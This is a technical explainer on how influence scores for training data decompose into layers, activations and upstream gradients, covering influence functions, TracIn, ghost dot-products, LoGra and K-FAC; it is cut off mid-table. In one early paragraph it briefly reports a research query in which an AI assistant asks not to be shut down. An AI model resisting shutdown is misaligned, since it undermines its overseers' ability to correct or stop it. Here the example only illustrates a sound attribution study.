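# How training-data influence scores split into layers, activations and gradients

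## Influence scores and the gradients they compare

An influence score estimates how much training on one example changes a machine-learning model's loss on another. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the text that came next. To trace a behaviour back to training data, a researcher picks a test case that shows the behaviour, called the query, and ranks training examples by their scores for that query. The query may be an image with its label or a prompt with a completion. These rankings help people find mislabelled data, decide what to train on, and work out what credit or payment data owners are due.

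Most of these scores are based on the influence function, a method from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). One of their queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For the largest model, the top-ranked training text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query.

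An influence score compares two gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight in the network increases. Because the weights are grouped into layers, the comparison splits by layer, and each layer's share splits into a part from activations and a part from gradients.

### From one extra copy to a formula

Suppose training has found the weights θ₀ that minimise C(θ), the average loss over N training examples. If one example z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises C(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead, and the best weights become θ(ε). Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing z. Retraining once for every candidate example would measure the shift in the weights directly, but this takes too much compute for a language model. The influence function estimates the shift for a very small ε.

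At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇C(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of C, which records how the gradient changes as the weights move. The chain rule turns the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on the query q:

dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

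A negative value here means that more weight on z lowers the query's loss. It is more convenient to let a positive score mean "helpful", so the influence score reverses the sign:

score(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the minus sign, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops it. Grosse and colleagues keep it but measure the log-probability of the completion, which is minus the loss, so the two minus signs cancel. On their scale, a value of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence raises the log-probability of the whole completion by 1. Values above 0.1 were rare, so even a top-ranked sequence usually accounts for only a small part of what the model does.

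The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient gives the direction in which z pushes the weights. The inverse curvature converts that push into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the loss on the rest of the training data would rise steeply and larger where that loss is flat. The query gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in the query's loss.

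The middle part of the score, the inverse curvature, can reverse the ranking of training examples. If a network has two weights and the query gradient is (1, 1), a plain inner product gives training examples with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1) scores of 3 and 1. If the curvature is 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the scores become 0.03 and 1. The first example has the larger gradient, but it lies along a weight that can hardly change without worsening the fit to the other data.

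### The curvature matrix and damping

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Deep networks usually have many equally good minima, so H may not be invertible, and developers usually stop training early, so H may have negative eigenvalues. In practice, researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, the average of JᵀBJ over the training data. Here J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and B holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that G omits the one term of the exact Hessian that can make the Hessian indefinite. G has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the cross-entropy loss of language models are.

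Some eigenvalues of G may still be zero. Adding a positive constant λ to all of them, a step known as damping, makes the matrix invertible, and the working formula becomes

score(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z),

with I the identity matrix. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which small changes would strongly alter the model's predictions on the reference data, as Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, put it. They also point out that a very large λ reduces the score to plain gradient similarity. The two-weight example shows this: with λ = 1,000 the scores are about 0.0027 and 0.0010, close to the original ratio of three to one. The choice of λ therefore affects rankings, not just numerical stability.

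G has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can invert it exactly for a large model. Common approximations such as K-FAC and EK-FAC treat the layers as independent.

### What the score approximates in a deep network

Even with G and damping, influence scores are poor predictors of the result of retraining in deep networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) deleted 20 random training examples per model, one at a time, and compared the actual change in test loss with the predicted change. For a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was −0.55 when they retrained from scratch and 0.22 when they retrained from the finished weights. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, it was 0.09 and 0.02. These correlations are rough because each comes from only 20 deletions.

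The same scores correlated at 0.98 and 0.81 with a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished model, converged or not. One adjusts the weights to fit example z slightly better or worse, while paying two penalties: one for changing the model's predictions on the training data, the other for moving the weights away from their present values. The PBRF is the way the weights settle as the pull from z varies. In symbols, it minimises

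(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ₀, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on training input xᵢ, and θ₀ now stands for the finished weights, whether or not they are a minimum of C. D is the Bregman divergence, a measure of the gap between two outputs that derives from the loss itself. For cross-entropy, the first term acts like training on the finished model's own predictions in place of the true labels. At ε = 0 the finished weights minimise this objective by construction, so the earlier derivation goes through and produces exactly (G + λI)⁻¹. The damping constant is the strength of the pull towards θ₀.

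Retraining differs from this local response for three main reasons. A new run may settle in a different minimum, nothing in retraining keeps the weights near θ₀, and further optimisation changes a partly trained network whether or not z is present. Bae and colleagues found that these three effects outweighed the numerical errors in the influence calculation on every task they tried.

A reader of *Influence functions*, an explanatory post on the method, objected that someone who wants to interpret a model cares about retraining rather than the local response. The post's author conceded part of the point, agreeing that if some data triggered an abrupt change midway through training, the local response will miss it. Grosse and colleagues expect the same failure for the formation of complex circuits inside a network. Retraining is not a stable reference either. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues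 (2025) report in *f-INE* that an example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. It is sensible to read a score as a description of the trained weights and nearby weights, not of the training history that produced them.

### TracIn and the case for curvature

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, does without the curvature matrix and follows training itself. One step of gradient descent on example z changes the weights by −η ∇L(z), where η is the step size. To first order, the query's loss then falls by η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z). Adding up these reductions over every step that used z gives the example's total influence. Since nobody stores the weights at every step, the practical version sums over k saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θₖ:

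TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ).

The sign convention is the same, so a positive score means that training on z lowered the query's loss. On a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate for a whole step correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss, so the linear approximation loses little accuracy there.

Pruthi and colleagues argue that TracIn suits duplicated data better than measuring influence by deletion. If a training set contains two copies of a text, removing one may change nothing even though the pair had a large effect. TracIn gives each copy credit for the training steps that used it.

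Without the checkpoint sum, TracIn is the influence function with the identity matrix in place of the curvature. Two tests suggest that this substitution makes the scores less accurate. Grosse and colleagues measured how well each kind of score tracked the PBRF on small networks and on their 810-million-parameter language model. Scores with curvature tracked it better than plain gradient products did on every task. For the language model, the training texts that plain products ranked highest had no noticeable relation to the queries.

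Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that carried a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept the queries that only the full-corpus model got right and checked whether the influence scores picked out the sentences missing from the reduced corpus. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest method. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar, which estimates curvature differently, did best on facts.

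Under either test, a text can score high without containing what the query asks about. With K-FAC scores on a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities (for example, Paris but not France), and 19% mentioned both.

The size of the gradients also affects the score, because an inner product grows with the length of its vectors. An example with an unusually large gradient can therefore rank high for many queries. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to divide the score by the size of the training gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues scale both gradients to unit length. They suspect that this moves very short texts up the ranking, and 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments such as a place name with a date.

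### One weight matrix, forwards and backwards

Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, and each matrix is used in two passes. In the forward pass, the matrix W multiplies an input vector a, called the activation, to produce the vector s = Wa. Appending a constant 1 to a lets W include any bias term. A nonlinear function φ then usually transforms s into the activation for the next matrix.

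The backward pass starts from the loss and works down through the layers by the chain rule. At W it delivers the upstream gradient δ = ∂L/∂s, which has one entry for each output of the matrix. An entry of 0.5 means that raising that output by a tiny amount would raise the loss by half as much. In a simple stack of layers, δ follows from the matrix W′ and upstream gradient δ′ of the layer above:

δ = φ′(s) ⊙ (W′ᵀ δ′),

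where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The activation summarises what the lower layers have made of the input, and the upstream gradient summarises how the loss responds through the upper layers. Together a and δ determine the gradient for W.

At the top of a classifier or language model, δ takes an especially simple form. The last matrix produces one number sₖ for each class or token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). If y is the correct token, the loss is −log p_y, which equals −s_y + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Its derivative with respect to s is

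r = p − e_y,

where e_y has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. This r is the prediction error vector. A model that gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when the second is correct has r = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The entries always sum to zero, and they all shrink towards zero as the model grows confident in the right answer. Every upstream gradient lower down is this error, carried back through the layers in between.

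### The parts of a transformer

GPT-style language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the embedding layer looks up a vector for each token. A stack of blocks with the same structure then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately using two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Both add their output to the token's vector, and normalisation steps keep the vectors at a manageable scale. The last block outputs the final hidden state. The output layer, or LM head, multiplies this state by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

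The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses at its tokens. A sequence of T tokens yields T activations and T upstream gradients at every matrix in the blocks. Attention mixes information between positions, so the activation at one token reflects earlier tokens, and the upstream gradient there reflects errors on later ones. Grosse and colleagues computed influence for the MLP matrices alone and held the embeddings, attention and normalisation fixed. They reasoned that the MLPs hold most of the parameters and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there, but acknowledged that they were probably missing some influence through the other parts.

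## Splitting a score into layers and each layer into two inner products

### The gradient of a weight matrix

A weight matrix W affects the loss only through its output, s = Wa. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the activation entry aⱼ and adds the result to the output entry sᵢ. Raising that weight by a tiny amount h raises sᵢ by h·aⱼ, which changes the loss by δᵢ·h·aⱼ. The derivative of the loss with respect to this weight is therefore δᵢaⱼ. Writing that product in every row and column gives

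∇_W L = δaᵀ,

the outer product of the upstream gradient and the activation. It has as many entries as W has weights, but the entries of δ and a determine all of them. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, one MLP matrix in each block has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Its gradient for one token has about 2.4 million entries, and 3,840 numbers fix them all.

From here on, a and δ belong to the training example, while a′ and δ′ belong to the query at the same layer. The inner product of two matrices multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

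Σᵢⱼ (δᵢaⱼ)(δ′ᵢa′ⱼ) = (Σⱼ aⱼa′ⱼ)(Σᵢ δᵢδ′ᵢ) = (a·a′)(δ·δ′).

Each term on the left is a factor that depends only on j times a factor that depends only on i, so the double sum is the product of two inner products.

One training step leads to the same formula. Gradient descent on the training example changes W by −η δaᵀ, where η is the step size. When the query's activation a′ passes through the changed matrix, the output shifts by −η (a·a′) δ. The gradient of the query's loss with respect to that output is δ′, so to first order the loss changes by −η (a·a′)(δ·δ′). If either inner product is zero, the update to this matrix has no first-order effect on the query's loss. If they have opposite signs, the update raises the loss.

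### Adding up the layers

The gradient of the whole network is the list of its layers' gradients, one after another. The inner product of two such lists is the sum of the inner products of their parts. For a network whose parameters all belong to weight matrices, this gives

∇L(z) · ∇L(q) = Σ_ℓ (a_ℓ·a′_ℓ)(δ_ℓ·δ′_ℓ),

where ℓ numbers the matrices. Apart from the step size, this is the TracIn score at a single checkpoint. The identity involves no approximation. An inverse curvature matrix reweights the vectors before the comparison, and keeping the product form then requires further assumptions.

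This example uses made-up vectors for a network with two layers. In layer 1, the training example has a = (1, 2) and δ = (1, −1), so its gradient has the rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The query has a′ = (2, 1) and δ′ = (1, 0), so its gradient has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4. It is shorter to multiply the inner products a·a′ = 4 and δ·δ′ = 1, which also gives 4.

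Layer 2 has two inputs and one output. The training example has a = (1, 1) and δ = 2, so its gradient is (2, 2). The query has a′ = (1, −2) and δ′ = 1.5, so its gradient is (1.5, −3). Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and summing gives 3 − 6 = −3. Multiplying the inner products a · a′ = −1 and δ · δ′ = 3 also gives −3.

The total score is 4 − 3 = 1. With a step size of 0.01, training on the example lowers the query's loss by 0.01, estimated to first order. The change in layer 1 alone would lower it by 0.04, and the change in layer 2 alone would raise it by 0.03. A total near zero can mean that two examples have little in common at any layer, or that large contributions from different layers offset each other. Scoring with layer 1 alone would rank this training example much higher than scoring with both layers.

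A bias fits into the same scheme. Appending a constant 1 to each activation turns a·a′ into a·a′ + 1, so the layer's score becomes

(a·a′ + 1)(δ·δ′) = (a·a′)(δ·δ′) + δ·δ′.

The last term is the bias's share, which equals what a weight would contribute if its activation were 1 for every example. In the two-layer network, biases would raise the score of layer 1 from 4 to 5 and that of layer 2 from −3 to 0, so the total would rise from 1 to 5. The bias's share compares upstream gradients without comparing inputs, which is one reason biases can harm attribution, as the section on the embedding layer explains.

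The outer-product form covers linear, embedding and convolution layers, which together hold most of a modern network's parameters. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts their share of trainable parameters at 99.9%. The form also covers LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices beside each of them, because the small matrices are themselves linear layers. It does not cover the scaling factors inside normalisation steps, which add their own terms to the sum and which many implementations leave out.

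A score does not split cleanly between layers that share weights. In GPT-2, the embedding layer and the output layer use the same matrix, so its gradient is the sum of a part from each use. The inner product of two such gradients has one term for each layer plus two cross terms, each the inner product of one example's embedding gradient and the other's output gradient.

### Sequences and token pairs

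For a text of T tokens, the gradient of a matrix in the blocks is a sum of T outer products, one per token,

∇_W L = Σ_t δ_t a_tᵀ,

and the inner product with the query's gradient becomes a sum over all pairs of a training token t and a query token u:

Σ_t Σ_u (a_t·a′_u)(δ_t·δ′_u).

For a training text of 1,000 tokens and a query of 100, each matrix contributes 100,000 such products, one for every pair of a training token and a query token, whatever their positions.

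It is tempting to shorten this by adding up the activations of each text, adding up the upstream gradients, and multiplying two inner products of totals. The result is generally different. Suppose a training text of two tokens has a₁ = (1, 0), δ₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and δ₂ = (0, 2). The query also has two tokens, with a′₁ = (1, 1), δ′₁ = (1, 0), a′₂ = (0, 1) and δ′₂ = (1, −1). The four pairs are:

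| Training token | Query token | a·a′ | δ·δ′ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The correct score is −1, the sum of the last column. The summed activations have an inner product of 3 and the summed upstream gradients have an inner product of 0, so the shortcut gives 0. Adding first loses the information about which activation went with which upstream gradient. A pair of tokens contributes only if both its inner products are nonzero, so a match of activations at one pair cannot combine with a match of upstream gradients at another.

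This also limits how well a layer's score can be divided into "the activation part" and "the gradient part". When each example has a single vector, the score is one activation inner product times one gradient inner product, but for texts it is a sum of many such products, and no single pair of activation and gradient totals reproduces it.

### Computing scores without forming gradients

The third column of the table forms a T×T grid of activation products, with one row per training token and one column per query token. The fourth column forms a second grid for the upstream gradients. Multiplying the two grids entry by entry and summing the results gives the layer's score without computing either text's weight gradient.

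The trick comes from private training. To limit how much a model can reveal about any one person's data, developers cap the size of each example's gradient, which means that they need its length. Bu and colleagues credit Goodfellow (2015) with computing that length from the grids that compare an example with itself:

‖∇_W L‖² = Σ_t Σ_u (a_t·a_u)(δ_t·δ_u).

They call this the ghost norm because the gradient never exists in memory. Saving this memory can make training possible where it otherwise would not be. Bu and colleagues report that two implementations that store each example's gradient could not fit even one example on a 24-gigabyte GPU for a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters.

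*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to compare two different examples and calls it the ghost dot-product. The paper's method, In-Run Data Shapley, assigns credit to training examples while the model trains. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff by averaging what each participant adds to every possible group of the others. Here the payoff is the fall in the query's loss during one training step. To first order, the effects of the examples in a batch add up, so each example's credit is its TracIn term for that step. An example's total credit is therefore its TracIn score computed over every training step instead of only at saved checkpoints.

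Wang and colleagues add the query to the training batch and run one backward pass on the sum of all the losses. One example's loss does not depend on another example's activations, so each example's upstream gradients at each layer are the same as if it had gone through alone. Ordinary training already computes the activations and upstream gradients, so the only extra work is to multiply them.

In a test on GPT-2 small, training with first-order scores took about as long as ordinary training, and both versions of the method ran more than 30 times faster than an implementation that formed every example's gradient. At each step, the first-order estimate of the change in loss was generally within 10% of the true change. Wang and colleagues used the scores to clean a sample of about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of training text. They removed the texts with negative scores,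 and the retrained model reached a test loss of 3.75 in around 25% fewer steps.

In-Run Data Shapley requires the query to exist before training starts, unless the developer saves checkpoints and approximates the scores from those. Its derivation also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. Most language models train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update by a running average of past gradients, so the score is no longer a simple product. Wang and colleagues use the plain version as an approximation for Adam.

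Whether the ghost dot-product saves memory depends on the length of the text. For a text of T tokens, the two grids hold 2T² numbers, while a gradient holds one number per weight. Wang and colleagues recommend the grids when 2T² is smaller than the number of weights in the matrix, and forming the gradients otherwise. For the GPT-2 small matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, 2T² equals the number of weights at about 1,086 tokens, just above the model's maximum text length of 1,024. For a 768×768 attention matrix in the same model, the equivalent length is 543 tokens. The better method can therefore differ between layers of one model, and Bu and colleagues choose layer by layer in their private-training software.

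Computing time sets a stricter limit. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the examples in each training batch against a few target examples that show the desired behaviour. The ghost dot-product needs separate grids for every pair of a training example and a target example, whereas the other methods can average the target gradients once. For a square matrix of width w, m target examples and texts of T tokens, Hu and colleagues calculate that the grids take fewer operations only when mT is below about w/2. At a width of 2,048, that means texts of up to about 1,000 tokens with one target, or about 128 tokens with eight.

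They propose an order of calculation between the two. If G′ is the target examples' averaged gradient for a matrix, the score of a training text is

Σ_t δ_tᵀ G′ a_t.

We form the target gradient once, multiply it by each training token's activation, and take the inner product of the result with that token's upstream gradient. This avoids forming the training texts' gradients, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to T rather than T². All three orders of calculation give the same score, but their speeds differ widely. The table shows Hu and colleagues' measurements for Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, in milliseconds per step for scoring eight training texts on one graphics processor.

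| Method | 512 tokens, 1 target | 2,048 tokens, 1 target | 8,192 tokens, 1 target | 512 tokens, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form every gradient | 414 | 1,128 | 4,091 | 587 |
| Ghost dot-product | 73 | 1,001 | 18,777 | 508 |
| Target gradient, token by token | 251 | 961 | 3,880 | 429 |
| Compressed gradients (approximate) | 39 | 106 | 412 | 40 |

At 512 tokens and one target, the ghost dot-product is more than five times as fast as forming the gradients, but at 8,192 tokens it takes more than four times as long. Claims that it adds almost no computation hold for short texts and few queries, the setting in which Wang and colleagues introduced it.

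### Compressing the two factors separately

The ghost dot-product needs the activations and upstream gradients of both examples at the same time, so each new set of queries that arrives after training would require another pass over the training data. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, point out that computing gradients for a language model's whole training set costs about as much as training on it once, often more than a million dollars. It is cheaper to compute the training gradients once, save them, and compare every later query with the saved copies.

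Full gradients are too large to save, and for long texts the activations and upstream gradients take up even more space. At 1,024 tokens, those for the 768×3,072 matrix come to 3.9 million numbers, compared with 2.4 million in the gradient. Earlier methods therefore multiplied each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving inner products. But for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 numbers per compressed gradient, Choe and colleagues put the size of the random matrix at 128 terabytes.

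Their method, LoGra, uses the outer-product structure to avoid both the full gradient and the large random matrix. It multiplies each activation by a small matrix P_i and each upstream gradient by a small matrix P_o, then combines the shortened vectors token by token:

Σ_t (P_o δ_t)(P_i a_t)ᵀ.

If both shortened vectors have 64 entries, the result is a 64×64 matrix with 4,096 numbers, which is 576 times smaller than the full gradient in the GPT-2 example. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) gives 64 as the default. The projection matrices for the 8-billion-parameter model shrink from 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte.

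Comparing two compressed gradients gives

Σ_t Σ_u (P_i a_t · P_i a′_u)(P_o δ_t · P_o δ′_u),

so the score still consists of activation products times upstream-gradient products, now between shortened vectors. The multiplication has to happen for each token before the sum, for the same reason that totals failed in the two-token example.

The implementation relies on the same identity. Beside each weight matrix, LoGra adds a small path that shortens the activation with P_i, multiplies it by a 64×64 matrix B, and expands the result with the transpose of P_o. B starts at zero, so the path doesn't change the model's output, but B still has a gradient. B's input is P_i a and the gradient at its output is P_o δ, so by the outer-product rule B's gradient is exactly the compressed gradient that LoGra needs. Ordinary training software can compute it without special code.

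Choe and colleagues tried both random projections and projections onto the directions in which activations and upstream gradients vary most. The second kind should lose little, because the directions it drops have small curvature and the damping constant already reduces their contribution. On Llama3-8B-Instruct and a dataset of a billion tokens, LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as the EK-FAC influence method and used a fifth of the memory. To check accuracy, they retrained only small models, where LoGra was competitive with methods that need more computation, so the evidence for its accuracy at the larger scale is indirect.

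*LoRIF* (2026) compresses further by replacing each compressed gradient with a low-rank approximation, a sum of a few outer products. With a single outer product, a 64×64 matrix would take 128 numbers to store instead of 4,096. This can work because the gradient of a long text is a sum of many outer products but is often close to a sum of a few. *GraSS* (2025) uses sparse projections, which take less computation to apply, and adapts them to the two factors because forming the gradient first would take as much computation as working with the full matrix.

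Compressing gradients can change which training examples score highest. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for question answering, selecting training examples separately for each attention or MLP part of the network. The model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, was 42.2% with exact influence scores and 29.0% with scores from 64×64 compressed gradients. The drop was much smaller when they selected examples separately for each matrix (from 48.3% to 46.9%) or made one selection for the whole network (from 13.7% to 12.8%). The size of the error is therefore hard to predict from the compression alone, so it would be sensible to check compressed scores against exact ones on a small sample.

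### Attribution to single training tokens

The token-by-token formula also divides a text's score among its tokens. The share of training token t is

Σ_ℓ δ_{ℓ,t}ᵀ G′_ℓ a_{ℓ,t},

where G′_ℓ is the query's gradient at layer ℓ. In the two-token example, the first training token has a share of 1 and the second a share of −2, which add up to the layer's score of −1. Colouring each token of a training text by its share produces a heat map that shows which passages account for a high score. This is useful when a text of several hundred words ranks near the top for a query and only one sentence in it seems relevant.

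This division still holds when the score includes curvature. The score is the inner product of the training gradient with a fixed vector, the query gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature matrix. Because the training gradient is a sum over tokens, the score is too, whatever the curvature matrix is. The only change is that G′_ℓ is replaced with its reweighted version. The query's tokens can be separated in the same way, and to explain a single word of the model's output, a researcher can restrict the query's loss to that word.

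The shares add up exactly. A token's share is the effect of the weight update that training makes at that token's position, not the effect of the token itself. Because of attention, both factors at that position also depend on other tokens.

Suppose the training text is "The capital of France is Paris" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. The model predicts "Paris" at the position of "is". The activation there can already contain information about France and capitals, and the error in predicting "Paris" enters the backward pass at the same position. If this text teaches the model the capital of France, much of the score may therefore fall on "is", even though that word has no content of its own. In the heat map, the word that the model was learning to predict is one token to the right of the highlighted position.

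In the layers below the top, the error on "Paris" travels back through attention to the positions of "France" and "capital", so these words can receive shares as well. Their shares reflect how the update at those positions would help the model predict "Paris" later on, and perhaps also the words in between. The heat map cannot separate these effects because the upstream gradient at each position is their sum.

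The last token of a text is an extreme case. If the training text ends with "Paris" and the model has nothing further to predict, no error enters at that position or flows back to it, so the upstream gradient there and the token's share are zero at every layer. Yet replacing "Paris" with "Rome" would change the prediction error at "is" and could reverse the sign of the whole score. Measuring what a word contributes therefore requires changing the word and recomputing the score.

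A position's share can still be used to choose training data. Hu and colleagues suggest selecting individual tokens to train on instead of whole texts, since the backward pass already provides each token's activation and upstream gradient. The mixing of tokens matters less here, because the goal is to choose which updates to keep, and a position's share measures the first-order effect of its update on the query.

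## How curvature reweights the two factors

Without curvature, each layer contributes (a·a′)(δ·δ′) to the score. An influence function puts the inverse of the curvature matrix G between the two gradients, and this inverse generally mixes every weight in the network with every other. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, restores the product form. It treats layers as independent of each other and, within a layer, treats activations as independent of upstream gradients.

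### From G to A⊗S

K-FAC starts from the fact that G is an average of gradient outer products ggᵀ. In a classifier or language model, the gradient with respect to all the weights is g = Jᵀr, where J holds the derivatives of the class or token scores and r is the prediction error vector. If the label is sampled from the model's predicted probabilities p instead of taken from the training data, the average of rrᵀ is diag(p) − ppᵀ. This is also B, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The average of ggᵀ for each input is therefore JᵀBJ, and averaging over the training inputs gives G.

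Grosse and colleagues use the term "pseudo-gradients" for these gradients with sampled labels. Using the true labels gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which according to Sindlinger and colleagues matches the Hessian only loosely near the optimum.

K-FAC first sets every entry of G that links two different layers to zero. What remains is one block G_ℓ per layer, and each block can be inverted separately. The score becomes a sum over layers:

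Σ_ℓ g′_ℓᵀ G_ℓ⁻¹ g_ℓ.

One block is still too large. For the GPT-2 small matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, G_ℓ has about 5.6 trillion entries. The entry that links the weight in row i and column j to the weight in row k and column l is the average of δᵢaⱼδₖaₗ. If activations and upstream gradients are independent, this average splits in two:

E[δᵢaⱼδₖaₗ] ≈ E[aⱼaₗ] · E[δᵢδₖ] = Aⱼₗ Sᵢₖ.

A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of δδᵀ. Their Kronecker product, A⊗S, contains every product of an entry of A and an entry of S. For the GPT-2 matrix, A and S together have about 10 million entries.

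Applying A⊗S to a matrix V of weight changes gives SVA, so applying its inverse gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹. For the gradient of a single token, V = δaᵀ, the result is

S⁻¹ δaᵀ A⁻¹ = (S⁻¹δ)(A⁻¹a)ᵀ,

which is again an outer product. Its inner product with the query's gradient δ′a′ᵀ is

(aᵀA⁻¹a′)(δᵀS⁻¹δ′).

This is the unweighted formula with one matrix inserted into each inner product. For texts, the score is still the sum of this expression over all pairs of a training token and a query token.

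The independence assumption within a layer can fail badly. For a matrix with a single weight, if a and δ are both 2 for half of the data and both 0 for the other half, the true curvature, the average of a²δ², is 8. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a², which is 2, by the average of δ², also 2, and gets 4. If a is 2 and δ is 0 for half of the data, and the reverse holds for the other half, the true curvature is 0 but K-FAC still gets 4. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) points out that K-FAC therefore cannot represent inputs that produce large activations and large errors together.

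Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) note in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* that each layer's A⊗S is exact in two cases. The first is a dataset with a single example, where the activation *a* never varies. The second is a deep linear network trained with squared error, where the pseudo-gradient is random noise passed back through fixed weights and so does not depend on the input.

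### What the inverse does to a comparison

Suppose A = diag(100, 1), so the first entry of the activation has a mean square of 100 over the data and the second has a mean square of 1. The training example has a = (10, 1). One query has the same activation and another has (10, −1). The plain inner products are 101 and 99, so the two queries look almost equally similar to the training example. With A⁻¹ in between, they become

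10·10/100 + 1·1/1 = 2 and 10·10/100 − 1·1/1 = 0.

A first entry of 10 is typical of the data, so sharing it is weak evidence of a connection between two examples. Dividing by 100 reduces its contribution from 100 to 1, and the comparison then depends on the second entry. Rescaling each vector by A^(−1/2) first gives the same result. The training activation becomes (1, 1) and the second query's becomes (1, −1), so the two are at right angles.

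A measures the mean square of the activations, not their variance. An entry that is 10 for every text counts as much towards A as one that alternates between 10 and −10, so reweighting also shrinks features that never change. Similarly, S⁻¹ gives less weight to outputs of the matrix that receive large upstream gradients on most data. If A or S has nonzero off-diagonal entries, the rescaling happens along its eigenvectors instead of along single entries.

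The inverse can also magnify noise. If one direction has a mean squared activation of 0.0001, two examples that each have an activation of 0.1 along it add 0.01/0.0001 = 100 to the inner product. Damping limits this effect, but the score is then no longer a product of an activation factor and a gradient factor.

### Damping gives each pair of directions its own weight

Let αⱼ be the eigenvalues of A and σᵢ those of S. From here on, aⱼ and δᵢ are the components of a and δ along the matching eigenvectors. With damping, a layer's score for one pair of tokens is

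Σᵢⱼ (δᵢδ′ᵢ)(aⱼa′ⱼ) / (Λᵢⱼ + λ), where Λᵢⱼ = σᵢαⱼ.

If λ is zero, the denominator is a number for i times a number for j, and the sum splits into a product of two inner products. If λ is positive, the score is a weighted sum of products in which each pair of an activation direction and a gradient direction has its own weight, 1/(Λᵢⱼ + λ). This sum reduces to a single product of two reweighted inner products only if the table of weights has rank one, meaning that its rows are proportional. With positive damping, K-FAC meets this condition only when all eigenvalues of A are equal or all eigenvalues of S are equal.

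Take A = diag(100, 1) again, with S = diag(1, 0.01) and λ = 1. The weights are:

| | α = 100 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| σ = 0.01 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99 |

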